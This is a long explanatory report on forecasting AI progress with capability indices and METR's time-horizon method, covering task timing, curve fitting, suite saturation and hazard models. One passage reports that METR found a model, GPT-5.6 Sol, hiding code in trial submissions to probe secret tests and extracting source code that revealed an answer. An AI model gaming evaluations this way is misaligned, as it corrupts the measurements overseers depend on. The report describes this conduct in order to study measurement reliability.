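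METR then studied the company from inside and estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. The index alone is therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic has reached its policy's threshold of twice the earlier rate. METR also used interviews and internal data to reach its overall judgment that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

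A ratio of slopes is sensitive to distortions in the scale. If the index stretches distances by 25 percent in its upper range, a true acceleration of 1.5 times will appear as 1.9 times. The ratio also depends on the starting pace. A developer that goes from 7 points a year to 14 has doubled its pace, while one that goes from 10 to 14 has accelerated by only 1.4 times. According to EconoTimes, METR cautioned that Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth, or overfitting to benchmarks, could have raised the estimate for the company.

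The apparent trend also depends on which AI models are included. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it. The unreleased models rule out that reading, but outsiders can't test them.

A trend that combines developers can hide what happened at each of them. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of notes that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, separates the ECI frontier by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could come from large-scale reasoning training, with the effect arriving a year later than at OpenAI. METR thinks AI assistance with research might account for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though with substantial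 uncertainty. Either explanation would produce the same scores, so forecasters can't use the index to choose between them. They should at least plot each developer separately before extending the combined line.

### When the general scale misses a danger

A capability threshold usually concerns one ability, such as attacking computer networks. A general index is a reasonable proxy for that ability only as long as it rises with the others. Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks included one dedicated cybersecurity test, Cybench, and the average AI model had results on about seven benchmarks. If a new model were a full unit better at hacking and no better at anything else, its index would rise by roughly a seventh of a unit if it had been tested on Cybench, and not at all otherwise. Conversely, a developer that removed dangerous biology from its training data might produce a model with a high index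 but little ability to help make a biological weapon.

Benchmark tasks also tend to be tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted ECI scores into the length of task an AI model should complete 80 percent of the time. The results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the conversion, but Naam attributes it to how messy real research is. METR similarly cautions that the AECI measures performance on tasks with checkable answers and may not reflect progress on less defined work.

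A forecaster can test whether the index predicts a particular ability. Ho and colleagues tested it on METR's time horizons by fitting a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60 percent of the AI models, then checking it on the rest. The index explained 85 percent of the variance, compared with 75 percent for the logit of GPQA Diamond scores and a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath scores explained 97 percent, but for only about ten AI models.

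Their split was random, so the AI models used for checking came from the same period as those used for fitting. For a dangerous capability, it is better to fit the line on older AI models and check it on newer ones. It is also better to check whether the index predicts the capability more accurately than release date alone, because two quantities that both rise over time will be correlated even if they are otherwise unrelated. If the newest AI models, or those of one developer, are consistently above the line, a forecast based on the general index will put the threshold date too late, and the forecaster needs a separate trend for that capability.

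## Expressing ability as human task time

METR's time horizon expresses ability in a familiar unit, the working time of a skilled person, whereas an ECI score of 154 means little by itself. The method resembles item response theory, but it measures a task's difficulty by timing people instead of using AI models' successes and failures. A task that no AI model has solved can therefore be placed on the scale.

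### From timing people to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers because they start without knowing the project. Someone who already knew it would probably be faster.

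If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale. Successful attempts of one hour and four hours have a geometric mean of two hours and an ordinary average of two and a half. METR estimates that using ordinary averages would make the times in its data about 25 percent longer. If METR has no reliable timing for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task for faults.

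METR ignores failed human attempts, because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer than six hours, so ignoring failures tends to make tasks look shorter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that taking failed attempts into account raised the AI models' horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

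METR then runs each AI model six times on every task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Many tasks belong to families of variants, and a model that can do one variant can probably do the rest. METR therefore weights each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine variants counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

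Finally, METR fits a curve to each AI model's results:

logit(p) = α − β·log₂(t)

Here t is a task's human time and p is the AI model's chance of completing it. The slope β is the number of logits the AI model loses each time the human time doubles. At a 50 percent chance of success the logit is zero, so the 50% time horizon is

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

At 80 percent, the odds of success are 4 and the logit is ln 4, or about 1.39. The 80% time horizon is therefore

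t₈₀ = 2^((α − 1.39)/β) = t₅₀ · 2^(−1.39/β)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β at roughly 0.6. The last factor is then 0.20, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. GPT-5 is a typical case, with a ratio of 0.18. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's estimates of its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

For an AI model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, the curve gives these chances of success:

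| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

The curve is shallow, and because it has only two parameters, it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If an AI model improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. Extrapolating to higher reliability is riskier still. The formula puts the 99% horizon at about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or 36 seconds in this example, but METR says measuring it properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time.

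On this scale, ability is log₂(t₅₀), so one unit is a doubling of the horizon, and a straight line over time means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially. If every human time were 25 percent too long, every horizon would also be 25 percent too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's results fit this pattern: an error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

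The equation also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found almost no increase in difficulty as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes.

### What a two-hour horizon doesn't mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are a person's working time, not how long an AI model can work unattended. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

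A model with a two-hour horizon may pass some two-hour tasks every time and fail others every time, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the same tasks more often would therefore do little to make the horizon estimate more precise.

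Long tasks, in METR's sense, can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as one long task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score. Horizons for mathematics are similar, but those for using a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because AI models misread the screen. Horizons on companies' own work are also much shorter. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the 80% horizons behind Naam's comparison as about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

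A manager also can't safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, and the model in the table fails nearly a quarter of half-hour tasks.

### How the task suite filled up

METR published results from its first task suite, now called Time Horizon 1 (TH1), in March 2025. The suite then had 170 tasks, ranging from software questions that take people seconds to research projects that take most of a day. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

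TH1 already had few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only six took between two and four hours, and most of those came from hacking contests. It suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them because Anthropic may have been cautious about training a dangerous skill like hacking. Published descriptions of the tasks would also let a developer train for the skills that mattered most to the score.

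In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR compares the two versions:

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

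The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR reused the TH1 estimates for the earliest AI models. The recent trend became steeper because the new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Switching the software used to run the tests explained only a small part of the difference.

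Adding more long tasks temporarily made the estimates for the newest AI models more precise. The last column of the next table shows the upper end of the 95% interval divided by the estimate.

| AI model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 1.8 |
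| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The first five rows are the January estimates. In March METR corrected an error in its fitting method, and the correction lowered recent AI models' horizons by up to 20 percent (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The last row, from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), includes the correction.

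METR bootstraps these intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample of task families, tasks and runs, refitting the curve and recording the horizon. If a draw leaves out most of the long tasks that an AI model failed, the horizon comes out very high. Cotra reports that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, including four reliably, and never solved the other five.

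In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Only five tasks in the suite were that long, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The following month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its ability. METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but a model well above the trend might have produced similar results.

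Cheating was a further problem in a suite with so few long tasks. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in trial submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. On another task, the model extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The three conflicting estimates given earlier for this model differ only in how METR scored such runs.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements with a new suite, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

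Those figures fit the older measurements reasonably well. Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.3 hours in November 2025, and doubling every 3.6 months from there would bring the horizon to 40 hours in about ten and a half months. But most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. If the estimates for the longest tasks were double the true times, the newest AI models' horizons could be overstated by a full doubling, equivalent to 3.6 months of progress.

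METR also added tasks that require judgment, which are hard to convert into hours. In one, AI models designed new evaluations and METR's staff graded them. None of the evaluations was good enough for METR to use. Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar", while every AI model a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has few such tasks, so it is hard to forecast how quickly AI models will improve at them.

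### Why an unbounded scale still saturates

The formula for the horizon has no upper limit, but the evidence still comes from pass rates on a finite set of tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours and there are five of them. With a β of 0.6, AI models with increasingly long horizons would be expected to do this well:

| 50% horizon | Pass rate on 1-hour tasks | Pass rate on 16-hour tasks | Expected passes out of five |
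|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 92% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 32 hours | 95% | 65% | 3.2 |
| 64 hours | 97% | 77% | 3.8 |
| 128 hours | 99% | 86% | 4.3 |

Three doublings of the horizon, which take nearly 11 months at the latest rate, add fewer than two expected passes on the longest tasks. One faulty task or one lucky solution could hide much of that progress. An AI model that passed every task would again have no finite horizon estimate.

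The information formula from item response theory gives a rough idea of how many tasks a suite needs. A task whose human time equals the horizon provides 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.09 units of information about log₂(t₅₀). If β is known and the tasks are independent, 44 such tasks give a standard error of half a doubling. The 95% interval then runs from about half to twice the horizon, which is about as precise as METR's estimates were before the suite began to saturate. With only five such tasks, the interval would run from about an eighth to eight times the horizon, though adding shorter tasks would narrow it somewhat.

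Keeping dozens of tasks near the frontier takes more human time as the horizon grows. If the horizon is 40 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 400 hours in a year. Timing 50 tasks of that length with two people each would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work, compared with 3,200 hours for 32-hour tasks. Each attempt would last ten weeks, during which the horizon would grow by more than half.

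METR can avoid most of the cost of timing people on long tasks by asking experts to estimate the times, as it did for most of the long tasks in TH1.1. The trend then depends on the accuracy of those estimates, and there are few completed human attempts to check them against. A forecaster should mark on the chart where the timed tasks end and fit the trend both with and without the AI models whose time horizons are beyond that point.

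### Other ways to weight tasks by difficulty

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, but a forecaster who knows roughly how long the tasks take humans can still convert it into a horizon. One score can't determine both α and β, so METR assumes β is 0.6, its average value, and finds the horizon that would produce the score.

The assumed slope, β, matters most when the score is high. On a benchmark where half the tasks take people 15 minutes and half take four hours, a score of 50 percent means a horizon of one hour, whatever the value of β. A score of 90 percent means a horizon of 11 hours if β is 1, 23 hours if it is 0.6, and 222 hours if it is 0.3.

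Scores on separate difficulty levels make it possible to estimate the slope, β. LiveCodeBench, a test built from programming competitions, labels its problems easy, medium or hard, and METR used the score on each level to fit α and β together. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the AI models had a β below 0.25. At that value, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, so human time only weakly predicts which tasks an AI model will fail.

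Expert labels like these are easy to collect, but they are only ordinal, so a forecaster has to assign a human time or some other number to each level. For freelance work, prices may not solve this problem, even though longer jobs should generally pay more. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with an AI model's chance of completing it. METR says it still doesn't know why.

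Hacking competitions provide another measure, the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took to solve a problem. Cybench, the cybersecurity test in Epoch AI's index, uses it to rank its tasks. Organizers already record this time, so it costs almost nothing to collect, but it depends on how many teams took part. Suppose a problem takes a typical team ten hours, and teams' times vary by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. The fastest of ten teams would typically finish in just under three hours, and the fastest of 100 in a little over one. Without an adjustment for the number of teams, first-solve times aren't comparable with METR's human times, or with each other when the competitions differ greatly in size.

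A simpler approach is to give harder tasks more points. Suppose a test has ten one-hour tasks, ten four-hour tasks and ten 16-hour tasks, and each task is worth one point per hour of human time. An AI model that solves everything except the 16-hour tasks has a pass rate of 67 percent but earns only 24 percent of the points. The weighted score leaves more room for progress, but it still stops at 100 percent, and the ten 16-hour tasks account for about three quarters of it.

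## Checking that human task time predicts difficulty for AI

Hours of work, first-solve times and prices describe what a task demands of people. They can serve as a scale for AI only if they also predict which tasks AI models fail. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, of UC Berkeley's statistics department, call such a scale "capability anchoring" and divide its construction into three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI model from the table of passes and failures, as in item response theory.
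2. Plot the difficulties against human time and fit a curve that converts one into the other.
3. For each AI model, find the difficulty at which it has an even chance of success, and use the curve to convert that difficulty into hours.

METR's method does steps 1 and 2 together. It assumes the conversion curve is a straight line in the logarithm of human time, so every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. A forecaster can test this assumption because step 1 doesn't need it.

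A bend in the curve changes how much a gain in ability lengthens the horizon. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. Gaining one unit of ability would then raise a horizon from 1 minute to 2, from 2 minutes to 32, or from 32 minutes to 64. Overestimating ability by a quarter of a unit would make the horizon twice as long as it should be between 2 and 32 minutes, and 19 percent too long elsewhere.

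### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian tested the straight line on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their baseline is METR's equation with a separate ability, αⱼ, for each AI model but one slope, β, for all of them. METR had already found that sharing the slope improves predictions. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the logarithm of human time, log₂(t), with a flexible function of it:

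logit(p) = αⱼ − β·f(log₂ t)

The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve, made of joined pieces, that can flatten but never fall. Nguyen and Fithian fit a single spline to all 26 AI models. METR had earlier fit a separate spline to each model and found no improvement over the baseline.

They also fitted an explanatory IRT model, which uses known features of the tasks to help explain their difficulty. The difficulty of task i is

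θᵢ = f(log₂ tᵢ) + family effect + task effect

The family effect lets a group of related tasks be harder or easier than their human times suggest, and the task effect does the same for a single task. This statistical model also lets an AI model's repeated runs on a task agree more often than independent runs would. In METR's data, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, while the baseline predicts about 60 percent.

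To compare the three statistical models, Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, then predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. Keeping families together stops a near-copy of a test task from appearing in the data used for fitting. They scored the predictions in four ways. Two scores measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities on all tasks, and the others measure only the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons. For the 80% horizon, for example, the penalty is 0.8 points for a failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for a success on a longer one. Applying each score with three weightings of tasks and families gave 12 comparisons.

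The spline and the explanatory IRT model both had better point estimates than the baseline in all 12 comparisons. The comparisons use the same runs, so they are weaker evidence than 12 independent ones would be. The fitted curves also show where the baseline goes wrong. Difficulty rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

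Much of the improvement in the scores came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the three fitted curves are nearly the same, so a forecaster who fits a trend only to recent AI models can keep METR's straight line with little loss. A forecaster who starts the trend in 2019 should check how much of the early growth happened in the flat stretch.

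This result can't be extrapolated to longer tasks. The longest tasks in this data take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should follow the same line. METR's newer suite, TH2, includes tasks longer than that, so the shape of the curve needs to be checked again there.

### Two plots for checking the conversion

The time-to-difficulty plot has one point per task, with human time on the horizontal axis and estimated difficulty for AI on the vertical axis. Nguyen and Fithian draw a fitted curve through the points and a band showing how widely difficulty varies among tasks with the same human time. They also draw a reference line that rises 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty for each standard deviation of log human time, the slope at which human time explains half the variance in difficulty. If the fitted curve is at least as steep as the reference line, human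 time is a useful predictor. If the curve's slope changes, equal ratios of human time don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty.

The conditional success plot shows the chance of success, in logits, against release date. Each line represents tasks of a single length, and the lengths range from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Widely spaced lines mean that human time strongly affects success. In the explanatory IRT fit, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes are close together, so an AI model whose horizon rises from 4 to 15 minutes has improved only slightly on tasks of any length.

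This plot is useful only with a flexible fit, because the baseline fixes the gap between two lines at β times the number of doublings in task time between them. With β at 0.6, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes would be 1.1 logits apart regardless of the data.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities, αⱼ, without converting them to time. They call these Rasch abilities, after the one-parameter version of item response theory (IRT). Once they chose a zero and a unit to match METR's chart, the abilities reproduced METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The horizons from their own explanatory IRT model matched METR's less closely. Some agreement was inevitable, because the abilities and METR's horizons come from the same passes and failures. Still, the comparison suggests that METR's chart is a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong.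 The straight line distorted the abilities little, because the flat stretch is short and each ability estimate draws on tasks of every length.

### Other kinds of work

Human time predicts AI success much less well outside software. METR's July 2025 comparison of domains included Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, and used video length in place of human time. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4 percent for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the typical lengths in those groups are one minute and 45 minutes, its score fell by about 0.14 logits per doubling of video length, compared with 0.6 per doubling of human time on METR's own tasks. Extending the trend would give a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which has little practical meaning.

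One possible explanation was that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. METR checked this on CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by only 0.9 percentage points per doubling of the relevant footage, and the 95% interval included zero. METR suspects that a longer video doesn't add steps to the reasoning. People can also skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure even of how long a person takes to answer.

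The relationship can also fade as AI models improve. On the science exam GPQA Diamond, human time seemed to predict failures well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR lists faulty answer keys as one possible reason. Near saturation, faulty keys can account for most of the remaining failures, regardless of how long the questions take humans.

Using a computer screen takes people little effort or time but can be hard for AI agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorts its computer-use tasks by how long a skilled user needs. Of the tasks that take more than two hours, 76 percent were hard for AI agents, but so were 44 percent of those that take less than 30 minutes. Agents did need more steps for longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the failures on short tasks to the demands of seeing and operating the screen.

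The broadest evidence comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 language models write answers to realistic examples of 6,648 work tasks from a US government database of occupations. People with experience in each occupation gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings and reported how long the task would take. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

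Mertens and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. This is about 0.08 per doubling, well below the 0.25 at which METR considers a horizon meaningless. In about half of the 22 job families, they couldn't distinguish the slope from zero. When they fitted METR's data, they got a drop of 1.08 per tenfold increase, while METR's usual slope of 0.6 per doubling would be a drop of about 2.0.

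Errors in the reported times would flatten the slope, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical error would have to be 5.5-fold to explain the gap. They think the kind of task is a more likely reason, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers. The type of occupation doesn't explain it, because computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of only 0.29. Their method may account for part of the gap. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, answers were limited to 700 words, and raters judged the answers by reading them. A rater may miss an error in a plan for a week's work that would be obvious once someone tried to carry out the plan.

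A flat slope can make ordinary progress look very fast. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's figure of 3.6 months for its latest suite. Yet the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both results come from a gain of about 0.36 logits a year. Divided by a slope of 0.27, that gain means task length grows by 1.3 powers of ten a year. With the slope of 1.08 from METR's data, task length would take 11 months to double. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, and a forecaster who finds a slope this flat should do the same.

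### The objection that the tasks are too tidy

Even if human time predicts difficulty perfectly within a test, the test may not resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart is therefore almost useless for judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His strongest evidence comes from METR's own 2025 paper, which lists five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones:

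- A program scores every task, which leaves less room for judgment.
- The AI model never has to work with or compete against other agents.
- Few tasks limit resources in any important way.
- A single mistake is rarely fatal.
- The surroundings rarely change unless the AI model changes them.

METR also scored its tasks on 16 signs of messiness. On the messier half of the tasks, no AI model available then succeeded more than 30 percent of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He adds that METR's own engineers fixed problems in their codebase 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders METR paid, so a task charted as an hour long may take a few minutes for someone who knows the project.

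Data in the same paper may explain the flat stretch. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead would make easy tasks take about as long as harder ones. Nobody has yet shown that it causes the flat stretch, but timing the reading separately would be a simple way to find out.

METR concedes much of the objection. It describes its tasks as "much cleaner" than paid work and reports that AI models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. Thomas Kwa, who led the original study, defends the rate of growth more than the individual horizons. In a January 2026 note for METR, he points out that the longest tasks take people about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even errors that grow with task length would have little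 effect on the doubling time.

Witkin replies that the errors could compress the scale. If one-minute tasks really take a minute but an expert could finish the 16-hour tasks in four hours, the range from shortest to longest would shrink from 9.9 doublings to 7.9. A doubling time of seven months would become nearly nine, so growth would be noticeably slower but still rapid.

The disagreement is then about whether the gap between tidy and messy work is constant. If horizons on messy work are always a tenth as long as those on tidy work, they reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, or about a year at METR's latest rate. If AI improves more slowly at messy work, the delay keeps growing. METR said in 2025 that it didn't know which was true. One reason to expect slower improvement is that developers can most easily train AI models by trial and error on tasks that a program can check. Newsroom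 America reports that in METR's November 2026 tests, AI models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but one round of tests can't show whether the gap is growing.

### Why success falls as tasks get longer

A horizon would be easier to trust if there were an explanation for the curve behind it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI model has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. With a constant hazard, success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon, t₅₀, is the half-life:

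p = 2^(−t/t₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An AI model with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. A chain of steps that must all succeed, like the tokens in Fogelson and colleagues' derivation, would produce this pattern. However, that explanation is hard to reconcile with METR's remark that single mistakes are rarely fatal.

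In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind. Another analyst had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds a parameter k for how the hazard changes:

p = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better still.

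For an AI model with a 50% horizon of two hours, the three curves give very different answers away from the middle:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 0.4% |
| METR's logistic, slope 0.6 | 24 minutes | 9 minutes | 36 seconds | 14% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 18 minutes | 5 minutes | 6 seconds | 9% |

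In the fits that Ord discusses, the Weibull and logistic 99% horizons differ more, by a factor of about twenty. He concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain. A safety forecast that depends on near-perfect reliability therefore shouldn't use a 99% horizon calculated from a 50% one.

Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of tasks can produce the same curve as a falling hazard, so the curve alone doesn't show that AI models recover from mistakes or find the later parts of a task easier. Suppose an AI model has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 73 percent on one-hour tasks, 45 percent on four-hour tasks and 36 percent on eight-hour tasks. The rate drops by 27 percent over the first hour but by only about 6 percent an hour between four hours and eight. The hazard appears to fall because nearly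 all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's logistic curve is compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task whenever the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5. More data of the same kind therefore can't determine which of the three is correct.

Repeated runs can settle it, under certain assumptions. If the hazard is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the chance that both attempts succeed equals the chance of a single success on a task twice as long. In general, the single task has to be 2^(1/k) times as long. An AI model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an even chance of passing twice in a row on a one-hour task if k is 1, and on an 85-minute task if k is 2.

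Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no AI model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five strongest AI models in METR's first data release, the intervals indicated a rising hazard. The estimate for GPT-5 implies that its horizon for passing twice in a row was about 81% of its ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it half.

The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. In METR's later release, none of the ten strongest AI models showed it clearly when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard ones, minute for minute, as short tasks. Another possible explanation for the result is that each task is either well within an AI model's ability or well beyond it, for reasons that human time measures poorly, so two runs often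 agree. Telling these explanations apart would take experiments that cut the same task to several lengths and run each version repeatedly. Until someone does that, the half-life is a convenient summary of the data but a weak basis for extrapolating to longer tasks.

### What to plot before trusting a time-based scale

Nguyen and Fithian's checklist begins with questions that need judgment: whether the tasks represent the work of interest, whether one ability per model and one difficulty per task describe the results well enough, and whether human time means the same thing from task to task. A forecaster who has results for individual tasks can check much of the rest with plots. The simplest plot, a count of tasks by length, would have revealed the gap in METR's original suite. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range where the time horizons of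 frontier models lay in 2025.

| What to plot | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks at each human time, with estimated times marked | Few timed tasks near the newest horizons | Don't rank AI models with similar horizons; add tasks in that range |
| Difficulty for AI against human time | A flat stretch, or wide scatter around the curve | Replace the straight line with a shared spline, or look for a better predictor |
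| Chance of success by release date, one line per task length | Lines that bunch together | Don't treat a rise in horizon between those lengths as a large gain |
| Each AI model's observed pass rates beside its fitted curve | Several points in a row on the same side of the curve | Refit with a more flexible curve before quoting a horizon |
| The slope for each domain, and for tidy and messy tasks | Slopes that differ, or fall below 0.25 logits per doubling | Use separate scales, and report pass rates where the slope is too flat |
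| The chance of passing twice in a row beside the chance of passing once | Curves that nearly coincide | Add new tasks, since more runs of the old ones will tell you little |
| Unconverted abilities beside horizons | A bend in one trend but not the other | Fit the trend to abilities and convert to hours only at the end |

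## Deciding whether a straight line is a fact about AI or about the scale

Even on a scale that passes every check in the last section, a straight frontier trend shows that AI is improving at a steady rate only if equal distances on the scale stand for equal amounts of ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that no current scale of AI ability meets this condition.

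We use a test score to infer what the test measures, such as skill at answering maths questions, and from that we infer the ability we care about, such as skill at mathematics. Rankings are usually right even if both inferences are rough, because an AI model that scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths. Measuring how much better it is requires both inferences to be almost exact. For example, a pupil who gets 6 questions out of 10 right isn't necessarily 50 percent better at maths than one who gets 4.

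### Where the distances come from

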